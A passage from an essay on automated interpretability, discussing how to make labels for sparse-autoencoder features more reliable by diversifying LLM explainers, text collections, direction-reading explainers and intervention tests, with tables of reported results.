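The table shows how this affects a label both explainers agree on. Each explainer is wrong on 30% of features, and when both are wrong, their labels match 60% of the time, as wrong answers did on the Helm leaderboard.

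| How hard the second explainer finds the features | Both wrong | Labels agree | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features hard | 13% | 61% | 87% |
| All features equally hard | 9% | 54% | 90% |
| Difficulties reversed | 5% | 48% | 94% |

Nobody has found two kinds of explainer where the features that are hard for one are easy for the other, but mixing methods still helps on average. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that explainers using methods A and B fail on a given feature, θ_A × θ_B is never greater than (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. A researcher who can't tell which method is better can use both without raising the expected rate of joint failure. If one method is clearly better, though, two explainers that both use it may still fail together less often than a mixed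 pair.

### Choosing a difference by the error it could expose

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers plan for diversity. They look for ways all the copies of a part could fail at once and change the design to prevent them. In one such failure, an aircraft crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach (2018) proposed a similar rule in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Another method adds support for a result if it could have exposed a rival explanation that the earlier methods could not. To apply the rule to a panel, a researcher has to ask what could make the explainers agree on a label other than its being correct, and then choose a change that would reveal it.

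| What the researcher changes | Rival explanation the change could expose | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's developer | One family of models tends to name the topic and miss the wording | Passages, prompt, dictionary |
| The passages or the text collection | The original passages left out part of the pattern | Explainer's habits, prompt, dictionary |
| The input, from passages to the feature's direction | The label fits the passages but not the feature | Dictionary, and often the labels used in training |
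| The evidence, from activating text to effects on output | The feature's main role is in what the model writes next | Explainer's habits, dictionary |
| The test, from predicting activity to intervening on the feature | The feature accompanies a pattern but has no effect on what the model writes | Dictionary, the researcher's choice of test |

The safeguard changes only the developer. Kohli's results suggest that this helps judges slightly, and the shared passages limit how much it can help explainers. It can still catch a mistake that only one model makes, and such mistakes may be common. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that different language models often explain the same feature differently, though it doesn't measure how often.

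### New texts for the same explainer

Han and colleagues show how much new evidence can improve labels without an explainer from a second developer. Their system, SAGE, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate explanations. For each candidate, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the candidate is right. SAGE runs the text through the subject model and measures the feature's activation, and GPT-5 uses the result to accept, revise or reject the candidate.

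Han and colleagues compared the results with ordinary labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same passages. They tested ten features from each of four layers in three subject models. The labels' generative accuracy, tested on newly written texts, rose on all 12 layers, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activity in other texts, rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

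One Qwen feature was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". GPT-5 tested this label with "won't" and "don't", but the feature stayed inactive, so the system narrowed the label to "can't". Explainers from three developers might well have agreed on the broader label, because it also fits "can't".

The larger gain in generative accuracy is partly expected, since SAGE revises its labels using much the same kind of test. Its repeated attempts may also have helped, apart from the new evidence. Texts written to confirm a label tend to miss what the label leaves out, such as the refusals, but SAGE can find a second pattern if one of its candidates or test texts happens to include it. For example, it found that a feature for the word "terrestrial" was also weakly active on "aquatic" when both words appeared in the same list.

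Passages from another text collection don't depend on what an explainer already suspects, so they may reveal omissions better. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the collection, one feature's label changed from bacteria to computer viruses. But nobody appears to have measured how much changing the collection reduces the errors that explainers share.

### Explainers that read the feature's direction

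The explainers built by He and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues receive a feature's direction instead of a set of passages, so an unrepresentative set can't directly mislead them. In this respect, they differ more from an ordinary explainer than another developer's model does.

However, both explainers learned from Neuronpedia's labels, and Meng and colleagues warn that theirs may inherit those labels' errors. If the labels usually describe a feature's strongest use and leave out weaker ones, an explainer can learn to do the same without being trained on any passages about apologies.

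Still, its labels sometimes differ in informative ways. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the direction-reading explainer wrote "forever". When Meng and colleagues checked the passages, the most strongly activating word was always "forever". Neuronpedia described another feature as energetic social activities and atmospheres, while the explainer wrote "lively atmosphere". The most strongly activating word was always "lively". Meng and colleagues picked these examples, so the examples show that such improvements can happen but not how common they are.

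Their main measure can't show how common they are either. It counts how often the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's, so an explainer loses points when it corrects a Neuronpedia mistake. A high score is good evidence that an explainer has learned the task but no evidence that it makes different errors.

### The cost of distance

An explainer that reads activations must interpret another network's numbers, which is easier if the two networks are alike. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, first circulated in November 2025) trained several models to label features of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted each feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a word. If the explainer's activations had a different number of dimensions from Llama's, a layer called a *projection* converted the direction first.

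Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. A language model rated how well each label matched Neuronpedia's label, and each label also received a simulation score. They also asked the explainers to describe the subject model's full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations |
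|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject model itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection learned from scratch | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, projection trained beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The subject model and its close relative did best. Qwen was only slightly worse on SAE features but much worse on full activations. It also needed more examples. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final match with Neuronpedia, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

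The developer's name is again a poor guide to how much two models differ. Llama 3.1 70B comes from the same company as the subject model and is much larger than Qwen, yet it scored lower than Qwen when its projection started from scratch. When Li and colleagues first trained the projection to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, the 70B model nearly caught up on SAE features. They didn't try this with Qwen, so a better projection might remove some of Qwen's disadvantage.

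Meng and colleagues also trained a converter that lets an explainer based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 label features of two smaller Gemma models. They compared it with explainers they trained from the smaller models themselves. On their strictest broad sample of features, the large explainer agreed with Neuronpedia more often for the 1-billion-parameter model (17.4% of features, compared with 14.7%) but less often for the 4-billion-parameter one (32.1%, compared with 39.4%). An explainer based on a more capable model can therefore outperform one trained from a weak model itself. But all three models come from Google and divide text into the same tokens, so the result doesn't establish that a converter would work as well between models from different developers.

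A loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the distant explainer makes different errors. In the earlier example of two explainers that were each right on 70% of features (φ = 0.39, with wrong labels that match 60% of the time), an agreed label was right about 85% of the time. A more distant replacement for one of them might be right on only 50% of features but err independently. If wrong labels still matched 60% of the time, an agreed label would be right only 80% of the time, which is less reliable than before. If they matched 10% of the time, an agreed label would be right 96% of the time, though the two explainers would agree on only 37% of features instead of 68%. Neither Li's group nor Meng's measured how often wrong labels match, so their results show how much accuracy is lost with a more distant explainer but not whether agreement becomes more reliable.

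### Effects on the output and interventions

A researcher can label a feature by its effect on what the subject model writes next by strengthening the feature while the model is writing, recording which words become more likely, and giving those words to an explainer. This could reveal an error that every explainer that reads passages would share, such as a superficial label for the Gemma feature that promotes words about reputation. Meng and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) for the finding that labels based on activating passages can miss effects on output. But the explainer still has to interpret a list of words, and its usual tendencies may affect that interpretation.

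An intervention can also test an existing label. The researcher uses the label to predict how strengthening or weakening the feature will change the subject model's output, then makes the change and checks the prediction. The output comes from the subject model, so a misconception shared by the explainers doesn't affect it.

Li and colleagues trained explainers to predict how interventions would affect Qwen3-8B's answers. They gave Qwen sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The explainers had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. After training, Qwen itself was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54%, compared with 5% for Qwen without this training. Another developer's model can evidently learn to predict much of what an intervention will do. However, the experiment replaced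 whole activations rather than single features, and the averages don't show whether Qwen and Llama failed on the same cases.

A researcher could strengthen the apology feature while the subject model answers ordinary requests. If "apologies in customer-service emails" were a complete label, the answers should contain more apologies but no more refusals. If refusals also increased, the label would probably be incomplete, even if three explainers had agreed on it. The researcher would have to count refusals as well as apologies to detect this.
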